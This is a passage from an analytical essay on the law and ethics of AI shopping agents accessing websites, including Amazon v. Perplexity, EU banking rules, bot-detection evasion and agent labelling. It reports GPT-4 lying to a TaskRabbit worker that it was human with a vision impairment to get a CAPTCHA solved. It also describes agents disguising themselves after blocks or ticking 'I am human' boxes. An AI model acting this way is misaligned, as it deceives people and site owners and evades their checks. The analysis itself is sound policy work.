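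The location of the computer also doesn't reliably show who is acting. Many office workers use a desktop that runs on a server rented from another company. If one of them orders shoes on that desktop, few people would say that the server company had accessed the shop's website. Acme does more than rent out a computer, because its model chooses the steps, but Perplexity's servers do the same for Comet.

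In comments following McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with an earlier dispute about Cablevision, a cable company that recorded programmes on its own equipment when customers told it to. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That suggests the user of a cloud-hosted agent could be the one who accesses a site, though the Cablevision dispute was about copyright, not hacking.

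*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) is harder to reconcile with the new ruling. Goldman says the facts are still unclear, but as he interprets them, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets, and RMG relayed some of their purchase requests through its own internet addresses. If the brokers were the users of a tool, Smith's reasoning might suggest that Ticketmaster should have sued them instead of RMG. But Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

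Two differences could explain this. First, if RMG relayed requests, its computers connected to Ticketmaster, whereas on the evidence the court had, Perplexity's computers didn't connect to Amazon. Second, Ticketmaster won mainly under laws other than the CFAA. The trial court granted an injunction based on copyright, contract and a ban on circumventing access controls, but found that Ticketmaster hadn't proved the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires. Amazon could therefore lose under the CFAA and still win on other grounds.

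Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each operator does for its users. An operator that crosses what he calls an "invisible line" would become legally responsible for the access. Operators would have to design their products without knowing where that line is, and defend expensive lawsuits to find out.

### Whose task the agent is doing

Orin Kerr, a law professor who has written extensively on computer crime, proposes a test that avoids these problems. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026), published before the appeals court's decision, argues that a person given someone else's password is authorised when, and only when, they are acting as the account holder's agent. Kerr compares this to a business owner who gives an employee a house key to feed the pets. The employee may go in for that purpose but has no general permission to enter.

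Under this test, the shoe shop's customer may enter the account, so an agent carrying out the customer's order may enter it too, whether it runs on a laptop or on Acme's server. If Acme used the same login to copy the shop's prices for its own database, it would be acting for itself and would no longer have the customer's authorisation.

Wu reaches a similar result but would have courts presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's authorisation. To defeat the presumption, the site would have to identify a particular access that served the agent operator's own purposes. One precedent is *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company downloaded Oracle's files for Oracle's customers with automated tools that the terms of use prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this didn't break California's computer-access law, because the customers were entitled to the files.

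| Test | Agent on the customer's computer | Agent on Acme's server | Acme also copies prices for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chesney's injunction | Acme needs the shop's permission | Acme needs the shop's permission | Acme needs the shop's permission |
| Smith's opinion | The customer enters, so Acme is probably not liable | Undecided | Undecided |
| Kerr and Wu | Authorised | Authorised | The copying is unauthorised |

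A test based on whose task the agent is doing makes more sense than one based on where its browser runs, because it distinguishes a customer's purchase from an operator's own project. That test also fits *Van Buren*, in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate. His department forbade searches for that purpose, but the Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. Wu argues that a ban on a customer's choice of software similarly limits how the customer uses an account they're allowed to enter.

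*Van Buren* doesn't settle the matter, however, because the sergeant used the database himself and the Supreme Court left open whether limits other than a login can make access unauthorised. Under *Power Ventures*, an operator that accesses a site itself still needs the site's permission, so in the western states Kerr's test is more a proposal than a description of current law.

The test is also hard for the shop to apply. The shop can see that Acme's agent opened 40 product pages, but not whether the customer asked for a thorough comparison or Acme was collecting prices. Wu responds that the shop can examine the requests on its own servers and obtain the rest from Acme during a lawsuit, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out whether a visitor is allowed in.

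Neither version deals well with an agent that a malicious page has tricked. It is doing a stranger's task, not the customer's or the operator's. If it transfers money or sends the customer's data to the stranger, the customer never authorised that, and the operator gained nothing from it. It makes sense to hold the stranger responsible under the CFAA, but negligence law seems a better fit for the operator's liability for a badly protected agent.

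### The platforms' case for a veto

Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling weakened website owners' control over powerful AI agents' access to their secure systems. Amazon said owners are best placed to guard against agents' rogue actions and unintended consequences, according to MLex (2026). It also accused the appeals court of ignoring the trial judge's findings of fact and refusing to follow one of its own precedents.

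The argument about risk has some force. A customer usually knows little about an agent's security, whereas the shop deals with disputed orders and hijacked accounts. Customers can also give an agent only the permission they have themselves, and a shop may offer accounts only for use in person. Amazon had clearly said it didn't want these agents, and Goldman, who sees both sides of the dispute, asks why the law shouldn't support that wish, given that site owners need the power to refuse access to hostile attackers.

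An Amazon spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an operator that lists a shop's products in its own app better than an agent that uses a customer's existing account. Such an agent is more like a driver whom a regular customer sends to collect dinner, and it would be stranger for a restaurant to ask the police to arrest that driver than to refuse to work with a delivery company.

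The main weakness of Amazon's position under the CFAA is that it relies on a criminal law to exclude an agent, even if the company has good reasons for the exclusion. If courts accepted this, any site could expose an agent's operator to criminal liability by sending it a letter. Wu adds that a general right to veto agents would expose Amazon to the same threat over its own Buy for Me agent.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose explanation of Comet the court quoted, welcomed the ruling and said large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of helpful tools. McCarthy, a lawyer, had complained in an earlier post, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, that Chesney ignored the novel issue of an agent acting as its user's representative. McCarthy was also pleased with the ruling, but notes that Perplexity may still face trouble under other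 laws.

Goldman worries that if the ruling means users are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon could in theory sue them under the CFAA or for breaking its terms. Smith's concern about making customers criminals suggests that courts would resist such a CFAA claim, but the opinion doesn't rule it out.

### Other claims a site can bring

**Contract.** An operator can be liable for breach of contract even if a CFAA claim against it fails. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the data company hiQ probably didn't break the CFAA by scraping public LinkedIn profiles, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

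A site's owner can also sue for trespass to its servers. In California, where Amazon sued, the state supreme court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the owner must show damage to the computer or interference with how it works. One agent that opens a dozen product pages would rarely cause either. The claim would be stronger if constant price checks by many agents slowed the site down.

**Anti-circumvention law.** The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ticketmaster sued RMG under this law, and the trial court accepted that a CAPTCHA was probably such a measure. A shop's page usually contains copyrighted text and photographs, so a site could try a similar claim against an operator that bypassed a block. The DMCA applies less clearly when customers can open the same page in another browser, because the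 block then restricts which software they use more than it restricts access to the page.

Ticket sellers have stronger protection under the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which makes it illegal to bypass the measures they use to enforce purchase limits. The law addresses the harm from bulk buying directly and doesn't depend on anyone's terms of use, so stopping ticket scalping doesn't require a general ban on agents.

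### Britain, the EU and the banking precedent

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes access unauthorised if a person has neither the right to control that access nor consent from someone who has that right. The shoe shop would say that it controls access to its servers, while the customer might claim the right to let others into the account. The offence is causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain access. This wording may cover an operator that sends instructions more easily than the CFAA's wording does, but it is still unclear how it applies to a customer's agent.

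EU countries have to make it a crime to enter a computer system without right by infringing a security measure, except in minor cases. The preamble to the 2013 directive that requires this says that breaking terms of service shouldn't be the sole basis for prosecution. An agent that only ignores a ban in a site's terms is therefore in a different legal position from one that defeats a technical block.

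Contract terms still matter in Europe. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a flight-price comparison site, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may restrict the use of its database by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects it. But the Digital Markets Act limits what the largest platforms can refuse. Amazon, for example, must give people who shop on its marketplace, and third parties they authorise, continuous access to the data from their activity there. An agent could use this right to get a customer's order history, but not to place an order.

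Banking is the clearest case in which legislators have decided whose permission counts. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their bank passwords, log in as them and copy the figures from the screen, a practice known as screen scraping. The banks objected to the security risk, and the apps accused them of protecting themselves from competition. Both sides have made much the same arguments about AI agents.

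The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gave customers a right to use such services for payment accounts they can access online. A bank can't require the service to sign a contract with it first. In return, the service must be authorised by or registered with a regulator, identify itself to the bank whenever it connects, and use the data only for what the customer requested. A bank can refuse access if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use, but it must report the refusal to its regulator. Britain adopted the same rules and also required its nine largest banks to build a common interface, which opened in January 2018.

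Technical standards that took effect in September 2019 let each bank either build a separate interface for these services or adapt the one its customers use. If a separate interface fails, a service may sometimes use the customer's login pages instead, but it must still identify itself. The EU thus ended anonymous screen scraping without giving banks a veto over access.

The rules also cover mistakes and fraud. If a payment service makes a payment the customer didn't authorise, the bank normally refunds the customer and can recover the money from the service if the service was responsible. American customers whose agents misuse a bank login have much less certainty, judging by the warnings banks issued in the autumn.

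In the running-shoe example, a similar law would let the customer authorise Acme's agent without the shop's agreement, provided that Acme was registered, identified its agent and used the account only for the order. The law would meet Amazon's demand for transparency but not its demand to choose whether to take part.

There are good reasons not to copy the banking rules directly. People can hardly manage without a payment account, which holds their own money, whereas a shop sells its own goods and its customers can usually buy elsewhere. Registration would also burden volunteers who maintain open-source agents. Regulators would need patience as well. The banking standards took effect nearly four years after the directive, and in 2020 the European Banking Authority still had to tell banks to remove obstacles they had placed in the way of these services.

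## What counts as evasion, and what drives it

No law like the EU's banking rules requires a shopping agent to identify itself to the shop, and site owners and agent operators disagree about how much the agent must disclose.

Evasion is conduct meant to stop a site's bot detection from recognising an automated visitor. An agent that the detector misses isn't evading it if nobody acted to cause the miss.

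### A scale of concealment

| Conduct | Example at the shoe shop | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking like an ordinary browser because one is running | The agent clicks in the customer's own copy of Chrome | No |
| Not volunteering a label | The agent's requests don't name Acme, and the shop hasn't asked agents to identify themselves | No |
| Declining to give a label when asked | The checkout asks whether an agent is placing the order, and the agent leaves the question blank | Only if the shop will take the blank for a "no" |
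| Affirming that one is human | The agent ticks "I am a person" | Yes |
| Posing as someone else | A scraper that the shop has blocked returns under Acme's name | Yes |
| Changing one's appearance after a block | The shop blocks Acme's agent, and Acme alters it so that the shop no longer recognises it | Yes |

A bot can mention Chrome in its user-agent string without disguising itself. OpenAI's example string for its search crawler lists Mozilla, a Mac, Chrome and Safari before the crawler's own name. An agent can also identify itself in other ways. HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* describes an agent that sends a generic Chrome string but signs its requests, so a shop that checks signatures can identify it.

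Whether an agent's failure to identify itself counts as evasion depends on whether the site requires it to. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves, so an operator that knows this and sends no label is choosing to withhold that information. A customer who has never read the conditions and doesn't know what their browser sends isn't trying to prevent detection.

An agent that openly declines to say whether it is automated leaves the shop free to refuse the order. Evasion begins when the agent, its operator or its user relies on the shop drawing the wrong conclusion. Leaving the answer blank is therefore evasion if the checkout treats every blank as coming from a person.

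A visitor that uses a false name can hide who it is without hiding that it is automated. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), Chen, Chen and Karray tested how sites treat agents by sending requests under the name ChatGPT-User from addresses that weren't OpenAI's. Any site could see that the visitor was a bot, and could have checked the address to find out that it wasn't OpenAI's. The blocked scraper in the table also uses a false name, but does so to get past the shop's decision to block it.

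An operator can change how its agent appears to a site after a block without making any false statement, but the change is often the best evidence of intent to evade, because the operator knows that the site has refused its agent. Some changes are innocent because they make the agent easier to recognise. For example, Acme might respond to a block by signing its agent's requests.

### When the agent shares its user's browser

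A local agent is the hardest case to place on this scale. Suppose a customer logs in to the shoe shop, looks at a few pairs, and then asks the agent to find a pair in size 42 for under €100. The agent opens a dozen pages and fills the basket, and the customer pays. Every request comes from the same browser, address and account.

The security company CHEQ calls this a "hybrid" session. A label for the whole visit would be wrong about the customer's own clicks, so each request would have to be labeled separately.

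Such a label looks technically possible. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, Claude's extension puts the tabs it uses into a coloured group so the user can tell them apart, and one of its permissions lets it identify itself to Anthropic's servers. But a label sent to every site would also reveal something about the user. Someone who uses an agent because they can't use a mouse may not want each shop to know which clicks they had help with.

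Ordinary use of a local agent isn't evasion, even if the shop's detector classifies the whole visit as human. The agent looks like the customer's browser because it is working in the customer's browser. It becomes evasion if a page asks the visitor to confirm that they are a person and the agent does so, because the confirmation is false. Anthropic says Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to handle it, which avoids the problem. It would also be evasion if the shop blocked the extension and Anthropic altered it to escape recognition, even though the agent would still be in the same browser.

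Customers can evade too. Suppose the shop bans all agents, blocks Acme's cloud-hosted agent, and tells the customer why. If the customer then switches to a local agent because the shop is less likely to notice it, that is evasion, because it changes the agent's appearance after a block. The customer can still order the shoes by hand without evading the ban.

### Cloudflare's report on Perplexity

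In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer service and the Comet browser, of hiding its crawlers after sites had blocked them. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) says customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

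To test this, Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, and barred all bots from them in robots.txt. It also blocked Perplexity's declared bots, then asked Perplexity questions about the sites. Perplexity's answers included details from the sites.

According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, more requests arrived that were labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and the addresses changed in response to blocks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

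Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed 3 to 6 million requests to Perplexity. The company said the requests came from Browserbase, which rents out remote browsers to many customers, and that Perplexity's own share was under 45,000 a day. It also said its agents fetch a page only when a user asks a question, and don't store the page or train models on it. Perplexity argued that if security companies treat such visits as malicious, people's access to the web will depend on whether those companies have approved their tools.

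The volume is hard for outsiders to verify because Cloudflare, which said it identified the traffic with machine learning and network signals, didn't publish enough for anyone to check the attribution. However, Perplexity's reply doesn't explain how the company could describe pages on new sites that had blocked both its declared bots. Perplexity acknowledged occasionally using Browserbase for "highly specialized tasks". If some of the requests made through Browserbase went to sites that had refused its declared bots, the conduct would be the same on a smaller scale.

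Perplexity's argument about users doesn't answer the accusation either. It may justify ignoring robots.txt, which site owners wrote with crawlers in mind, but it doesn't justify coming back under another name. Perplexity compared itself with Google, whose user-triggered fetchers also generally ignore robots.txt, but Google's fetchers identify themselves, so a site that objects can still block them.

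The reply also suggested that Cloudflare doesn't understand how AI assistants work. Daring Fireball (2025) countered that Cloudflare had praised OpenAI's assistant after giving it the same test. That assistant, ChatGPT-User, read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare replaced the ban in the file with a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no further visits under other names.

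Cloudflare says Perplexity changed how it appeared to websites after being blocked. Amazon alleges the same of Perplexity's Comet browser, but Perplexity disputes that it did so knowingly.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

The best-known case of an AI system claiming to be human comes from a test in 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. OpenAI described the case in the model's system card, a report on its risks, and the AI Incident Database reproduces the passage.

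In a test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, apparently half-joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it wasn't a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker then supplied the answer.

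GPT-4 lied only to the worker. The website would have received a correct CAPTCHA answer from a person. The excuse was believable because CAPTCHAs do shut out blind people. If such lies became common, workers might stop believing people who need the help.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, an essay in the model's defence, shows how much the human testers had arranged. They gave GPT-4 the details of a debit card with $250 on it, and its initial task was to get a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service and send back the login. The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 would have decided on its own to recruit a helper. ARC also found that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves. These points have less bearing on the lie, because the system card records the model's reasoning for it.

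### What operators say their agents do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity each have a named bot that opens pages when a user asks for them. All four companies publish the IP addresses these bots use, but the bots differ in how they treat robots.txt.

| Bot | What its operator says about robots.txt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply", because a user started the visit |
| Claude-User | It follows them |
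| Google-Agent | Fetchers of this kind generally ignore them |
| Perplexity-User | A visit that a user requests is different from crawling |

A bot that gives its name and ignores robots.txt isn't evading detection. The site's owner may resent the visit but can see who made it and block the next one. Under its current wording, OpenAI does not promise that ChatGPT-User will obey robots.txt, though Cloudflare saw it do so in 2025.

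Anthropic says its bots won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs on sites they crawl. That statement covers its crawlers and fetchers. The browsers Anthropic hosts for Claude use a different name, Claude-Agent.

Operators are also more open about agents that run on their own servers than about local ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that this cloud-hosted browser signs its requests, and gives site owners instructions for allowing the browser through controls from Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security. At launch, the browser can't log in to websites or make payments. Google says that Google-Agent, which runs on Google's infrastructure, identifies itself in its user-agent string and signs some of its requests.

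The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry found no documented way for Comet, Perplexity's local agent, to identify itself to sites. It cites outside reports that Comet sends the same user-agent string as Chrome. Meta's position on Muse is less clear, because Amazon complained about disclosure and Meta's reported replies address other matters, such as passwords.

Such gaps were normal at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no stated policy of telling users or third parties by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven published a stable name and IP address range that sites could check. Six explicitly used Chrome-like user-agent strings and home or local connections, and 16 had no clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they access the web.

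These figures cover only what is documented, since Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behave. An agent may identify itself even if its operator hasn't documented that it does. But the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### What a label costs

An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows why an operator might prefer not to label its agent. In October 2026 they requested pages from 4,705 of the most popular websites, changing only the name in the user-agent string. Of the sites that accepted requests labeled as Chrome, 21% refused ChatGPT-User and 18% refused Claude-User, but only about 6% refused an unknown research bot. Across the AI names they tested, the name alone accounted for 61% to 69% of refusals, depending on the network.

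The sites mostly refused these requests because the sender had not proved it was the bot it claimed to be. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of Claude-User, and it received 77% of them. The fetcher did not retrieve another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked only 2%. An imitation of Google's search crawler did about as badly as the imitation of ChatGPT-User.

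A company that can prove who it is therefore loses little access by labeling its agent, but the loss is large for one that can't, such as a small developer with an open-source agent. The experiment covered only public pages, without logging in or buying anything. Refusals could be more common at logins and checkouts, and a verified name may help less there.

A labelled agent may also receive a different page. One major news publisher served an advertising page with a bank's sponsored text to every visitor labelled with an AI name, but not to people or Google's search crawler. This is rare so far. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the page served to browsers. But if an agent repeats sponsored text to its user, the user has no way to recognise it as an advertisement.

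### When labelling pays

Suppose Acme has to choose one policy for all its agent's visits. With a label, the agent succeeds on 95% of visits to sites that admit agents and never succeeds elsewhere, while an unlabelled agent succeeds on 60% of visits to either kind of site. If a share *a* of visits go to sites that admit agents, labelling gives an overall success rate of 0.95 × *a*, which is higher than 60% only when *a* is more than 0.60 / 0.95, or about 63%.

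Experiments by Wang and colleagues and others suggest that detection can improve. If it does, and only 20% of unlabelled visits succeed, the threshold falls to 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21%.

| Visits that go to admitting sites | Success with a label | Better choice if unlabelled visits succeed 60% of the time | Better choice if they succeed 20% of the time |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 15% | 14% | No label | No label |
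| 50% | 48% | No label | Label |
| 80% | 76% | Label | Label |

The numbers are invented, but they show that detection and admission have different effects. When half of visits go to admitting sites, Acme responds to better detection by labeling its agent, but its customers' success rate still falls from 60% to 48%. When only 15% do, Acme keeps hiding its agent and its customers succeed 20% of the time. A better disguise that restored the 60% rate would then triple their success rate. When 80% of visits go to admitting sites, the same disguise would gain Acme nothing.

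Shops also gain little from building a way to admit labelled agents if hardly any agents carry labels, and operators gain little from labels if hardly any shops admit them. Each side can be acting sensibly even though both would do better if they changed together.

Acme might also use its label only where it helps, which is roughly what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. If half of visits go to sites that admit labelled agents and detection is good, this would succeed on 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5% of visits, compared with 47.5% for honest labelling.

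The main deterrent is the penalty for being caught. Suppose the admitting sites then withdraw their special treatment, as Cloudflare did when it removed Perplexity from its list, and Acme's success rate falls to 20% everywhere. Honest labelling is then the better policy if the chance of exposure is above about 27%. If sites are poor at detecting bots, the penalty doesn't work, because Acme would still succeed on 60% of its visits after exposure, more than it could by being honest. Exposure can also bring lawsuits and bad publicity, but a small, little-known developer may not fear either.

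Some companies openly advertise agent tools as able to get past bot detection, as Staufer and colleagues note.

### Who pays for each round

In its report on Perplexity, Cloudflare predicted that the behaviour it described would almost certainly change once the report was published, and that its own methods would change in response. Operators pay engineers to make agents harder to detect, and shops pay security companies to detect them again. Customers of the operators and shops eventually pay for both, and the security companies earn money from each round of changes.

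People face extra checks when agents disguise themselves as ordinary browsers. If an agent looks like Chrome on a Mac, a site has more reason to check everyone who uses that combination. Cloudflare advised site owners who didn't want to block the suspected Perplexity traffic to challenge it instead, so that real people could get through. Suppose a shop with 930,000 human visits makes its detector stricter to catch disguised agents, and the share of those visits it challenges rises from 1% to 3%. That is another 18,600 challenges, or about 52 hours of people's time at ten seconds each. People who share an internet address with many others, and those who use assistive technology, would probably be challenged most often.

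Refusals also affect people who ask an honest agent a question. Chen and colleagues had six language models summarise web pages and answer questions about them, sometimes from the real page and sometimes from the block page that a labelled agent had received. For nearly all of the 38 blocked pages, using the block page led to a materially different answer. Someone who sees only the answer may not realise that the agent never read the real page.

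### What would end the contest

Better detection alone won't end evasion while most sites refuse agents, because operators who gain nothing by labelling their agents will keep finding ways to disguise them. Operators also need sites that admit labelled agents and a way to prove that the labels are genuine. Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests as proof, since a small developer can sign them without owning a block of internet addresses.

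A few companies could change the incentives quickly. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the sites in the experiment but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User and fewer than 1% refused the unknown bot, which suggests a rule aimed at AI names. If both companies admitted verified agents unless a site's owner objected, the share of visits on which agents benefit from identifying themselves could rise sharply within weeks, but two companies would then be making the decision about access.

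Site owners could reduce evasion by publishing their rules. In the experiment, 88% of the refusals of user-requested fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt file didn't bar them. An operator that follows the file can't tell such a refusal from a fault, and will be tempted to try again another way. A plain notice like Amazon's removes that excuse, although an operator still has a reason to hide from a shop that refuses every agent.

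## Should an agent ever evade detection for its user?

An operator can have a reason to hide its agent without being justified in hiding it. Suppose the shoe shop has blocked Acme's agent, and Acme could alter the agent so the shop no longer recognises it. The customer would get the running shoes, and the shop would make a sale it had tried to refuse. Whether Acme would wrong anyone depends on what a shop may demand of its visitors and what customers may do with their own software.

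### The case for hiding

People who defend agents often reason as follows:

1. The agent is the user's instrument, as a browser is.
2. People may use any software they like to do what they are entitled to do.
3. A website has no claim to know which software that is.
4. An agent therefore need not reveal itself.

Perplexity has come closest to making the whole argument. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet* reports that, in its dispute with Amazon over the Comet browser, Perplexity maintained that an agent inherits its user's permissions and compared Amazon to a platform trying to stop people from hiring assistants. Perplexity later told the appeals court that an agent shopping on Amazon acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

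Several digital-rights groups backed Perplexity in court on the question of whether it had broken computer-crime law. That doesn't commit them to the view that agents may deceive websites.

**The agent as instrument.** The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, two American civil-liberties organisations, told the court that a service acting at a user's request and with their consent "stands in the user's shoes" (ACLU and Knight Institute, 2026). When the court ruled for Perplexity, the Knight Institute called the decision "a win for user control".

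But the user may not be the only one controlling the agent. Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the IETF proposal for anonymous bots, supports agentic browsers in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, but notes that a browser's maker could send its own commands through the user's computer, whatever the user had asked for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that the company deploying an agent can influence it to benefit the company at the user's expense. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) argues that agency law, the law on people who act for others, lacks adequate tools to deal with such hidden influences.

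Human assistants can be disloyal too, and they are still assistants. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes a legal duty on developers and deployers to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task. An agent that meets this standard is the user's instrument, as the argument requires. But the shop can't tell from the outside whether Acme's agent meets it, so the shop has a reason to want to know whose agent it is.

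**Any software for a permitted purpose.** Rescorla bases this position on a long-standing principle of web design. The W3C's design principles put users' needs first when interests conflict, and an Internet Architecture Board document is titled "The Internet is for End-Users". Rescorla argues that if a site's terms could dictate what software its visitors use, the site could also forbid ad blockers and sue browser makers that include one. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026) adds password managers and screen readers to the tools at risk. It cites a 2020 letter in which Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws for changing how people experience Facebook.

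The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents over 2,200 American publishers, replies that users can't "pass along" their access to a bot once the site's owner has told the bot's operator to stay out. On this view, customers may shop only on the shop's conditions, so the opposing argument assumes the entitlement in dispute.

The ad-blocker comparison also has limits. An ad blocker changes what appears on the user's own screen, whereas an agent places orders that the shop has to ship and perhaps refund. A password manager, which fills in a login form, is a closer match. Defenders can fairly say that the customer could have sent each of the agent's requests by hand. That argument is good when the agent buys one pair of shoes, but it gets weaker as the agent does more than the customer would ever have done.

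One argument for allowing evasion is that sites have no right to know what software a visitor uses. Browsers have misdescribed themselves for years. According to Eric Rescorla's Educated Guesswork, Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's user-agent string, and Brave often does something similar, because some sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Rescorla sees nothing unusual in the AI browser Comet doing the same.

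Amazon and the publishers say they need to know more than which browser a visitor uses. In the letter to Perplexity, Kaba argued that disclosure lets Amazon monitor agents, restrict those that create security risks, and talk to their operators about problems. The News/Media Alliance says that advertisers pay for human readers, and that affiliate links earn a publisher commission only when people follow them and buy something. Unlabelled agents make a site's audience figures less reliable.

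A site can find information useful, such as a customer's income, without having a right to it. It has a stronger claim to information that affects its own risk, so the shoe shop has more reason to ask whether software placed an order than whether software read a product page.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that an agent may stay silent. Justifying a false answer requires a further premise, that people may lie when asked a question nobody had the right to ask. This is plausible in some cases. For example, German labour courts let a job applicant answer falsely if an employer unlawfully asks whether she is pregnant. But the premise excuses a lie at the checkout only if the shop has no right to ask whether software is placing the order, and the shop has a fair claim to ask because of the risk it bears.

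### What refusals cost users

Four other arguments rest on the harm that sites do by refusing agents.

A person who can't use a mouse may depend on an agent to shop at all. Rescorla quotes Mozilla's view that people who browse with assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission". A shop that bans all agents also bans the one this customer relies on, probably without having considered such customers.

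**Privacy.** A label on each request might reveal a disability, or suggest that the customer is comparing prices elsewhere.

**Competition.** EFF cites an estimate that airlines' efforts to undermine fare-comparison services cost American consumers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares rising more than 20%. It also says that Rufus, Amazon's assistant at the time, gave information only about products sold on Amazon. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that truly independent agents could counterbalance dominant platforms by helping people find the best deals and avoid manipulative page designs.

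**Wrongful blocks.** Detectors make mistakes, and the customer whose agent a shop blocks by accident has done nothing to deserve it.

These are good reasons for sites to admit agents, but they support evasion only where no honest route works. The fare-comparison estimate, for instance, shows the value of letting people compare prices, but that doesn't mean the comparison services should have disguised themselves.

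### The case against hiding

Opponents of evasion make five main claims:

1. An agent that passes a check for humans asserts something false.
2. Deceiving a third party needs a better reason than the user's convenience.
3. Owners may set conditions for entering their sites.
4. Agents act at a scale that no person can.
5. If agents evade detection in general, everyone bears the cost.

Cloudflare has proposed a code of conduct that reflects most of these. Romm and Hufnagel, in *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, ask AI companies to publish information about their bots, and ask that each bot:

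- truthfully identify itself, eventually with a cryptographic signature
- have one purpose and declare it
- respect site owners' preferences "where proportionate and technically feasible"
- act with good intent, which rules out flooding sites and deceiving them

The last of these principles forbids "stealth tactics" to dodge detection, such as changing a user-agent string, with no exception for bots acting at a user's request. The principles are more useful for judging whether a bot is honest than for deciding what it should be allowed to access. Romm and Hufnagel wrote mainly about crawlers, and the three purposes they suggest (search, AI input and training) don't cover tasks like buying shoes for a user. They also count ignoring robots.txt as a stealth tactic, although a bot that does so under its own name isn't hiding anything.

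Amazon likewise says that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a company's decision about whether to take part. These demands are separate, since Acme could label its agent and still contest the shop's refusal in public, in court or before a regulator. But the customer couldn't use the agent at the shop in the meantime, so operators that disagree with the second demand are tempted to hide their agents.

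### Whether ticking a box asserts anything

A visitor who ticks a box marked "I am human" makes a statement, just like one who ticks "I am over 18", because visitors know how the site will interpret the click. It is less clear whether passing other checks amounts to a statement. Someone who types out distorted letters demonstrates an ability but states nothing, and a visitor may pass a check that runs in the background without doing anything in particular.

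An agent can deceive a site without stating anything. People who leave the lights on when they go away are trying to deceive burglars, and few would call it wrong, because burglars have no right to know whether anyone is home. An agent that solves a puzzle to pass as a person on a shop's site also deceives through its actions, and whether that is wrong depends on whether the shop has a right to know that no person is there.

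Defenders could object that the customer is the one making the statement. If the agent is only an instrument, then the customer, who is human, has used it to tick the box. Educated Guesswork is similarly relaxed about an agent that claims to be human at a CAPTCHA, arguing that the whole point of an agentic browser is to act as the user would.

Whether an answer is true depends on what the question means. If a manager has a secretary sign a form that reads "I have read this report myself", the statement is false unless the manager has read it. Ticking the box at the checkout normally means that a person is operating the page, not just that the account belongs to one. That is close to true if the customer is watching and tells the agent to tick it, but false if the customer is asleep.

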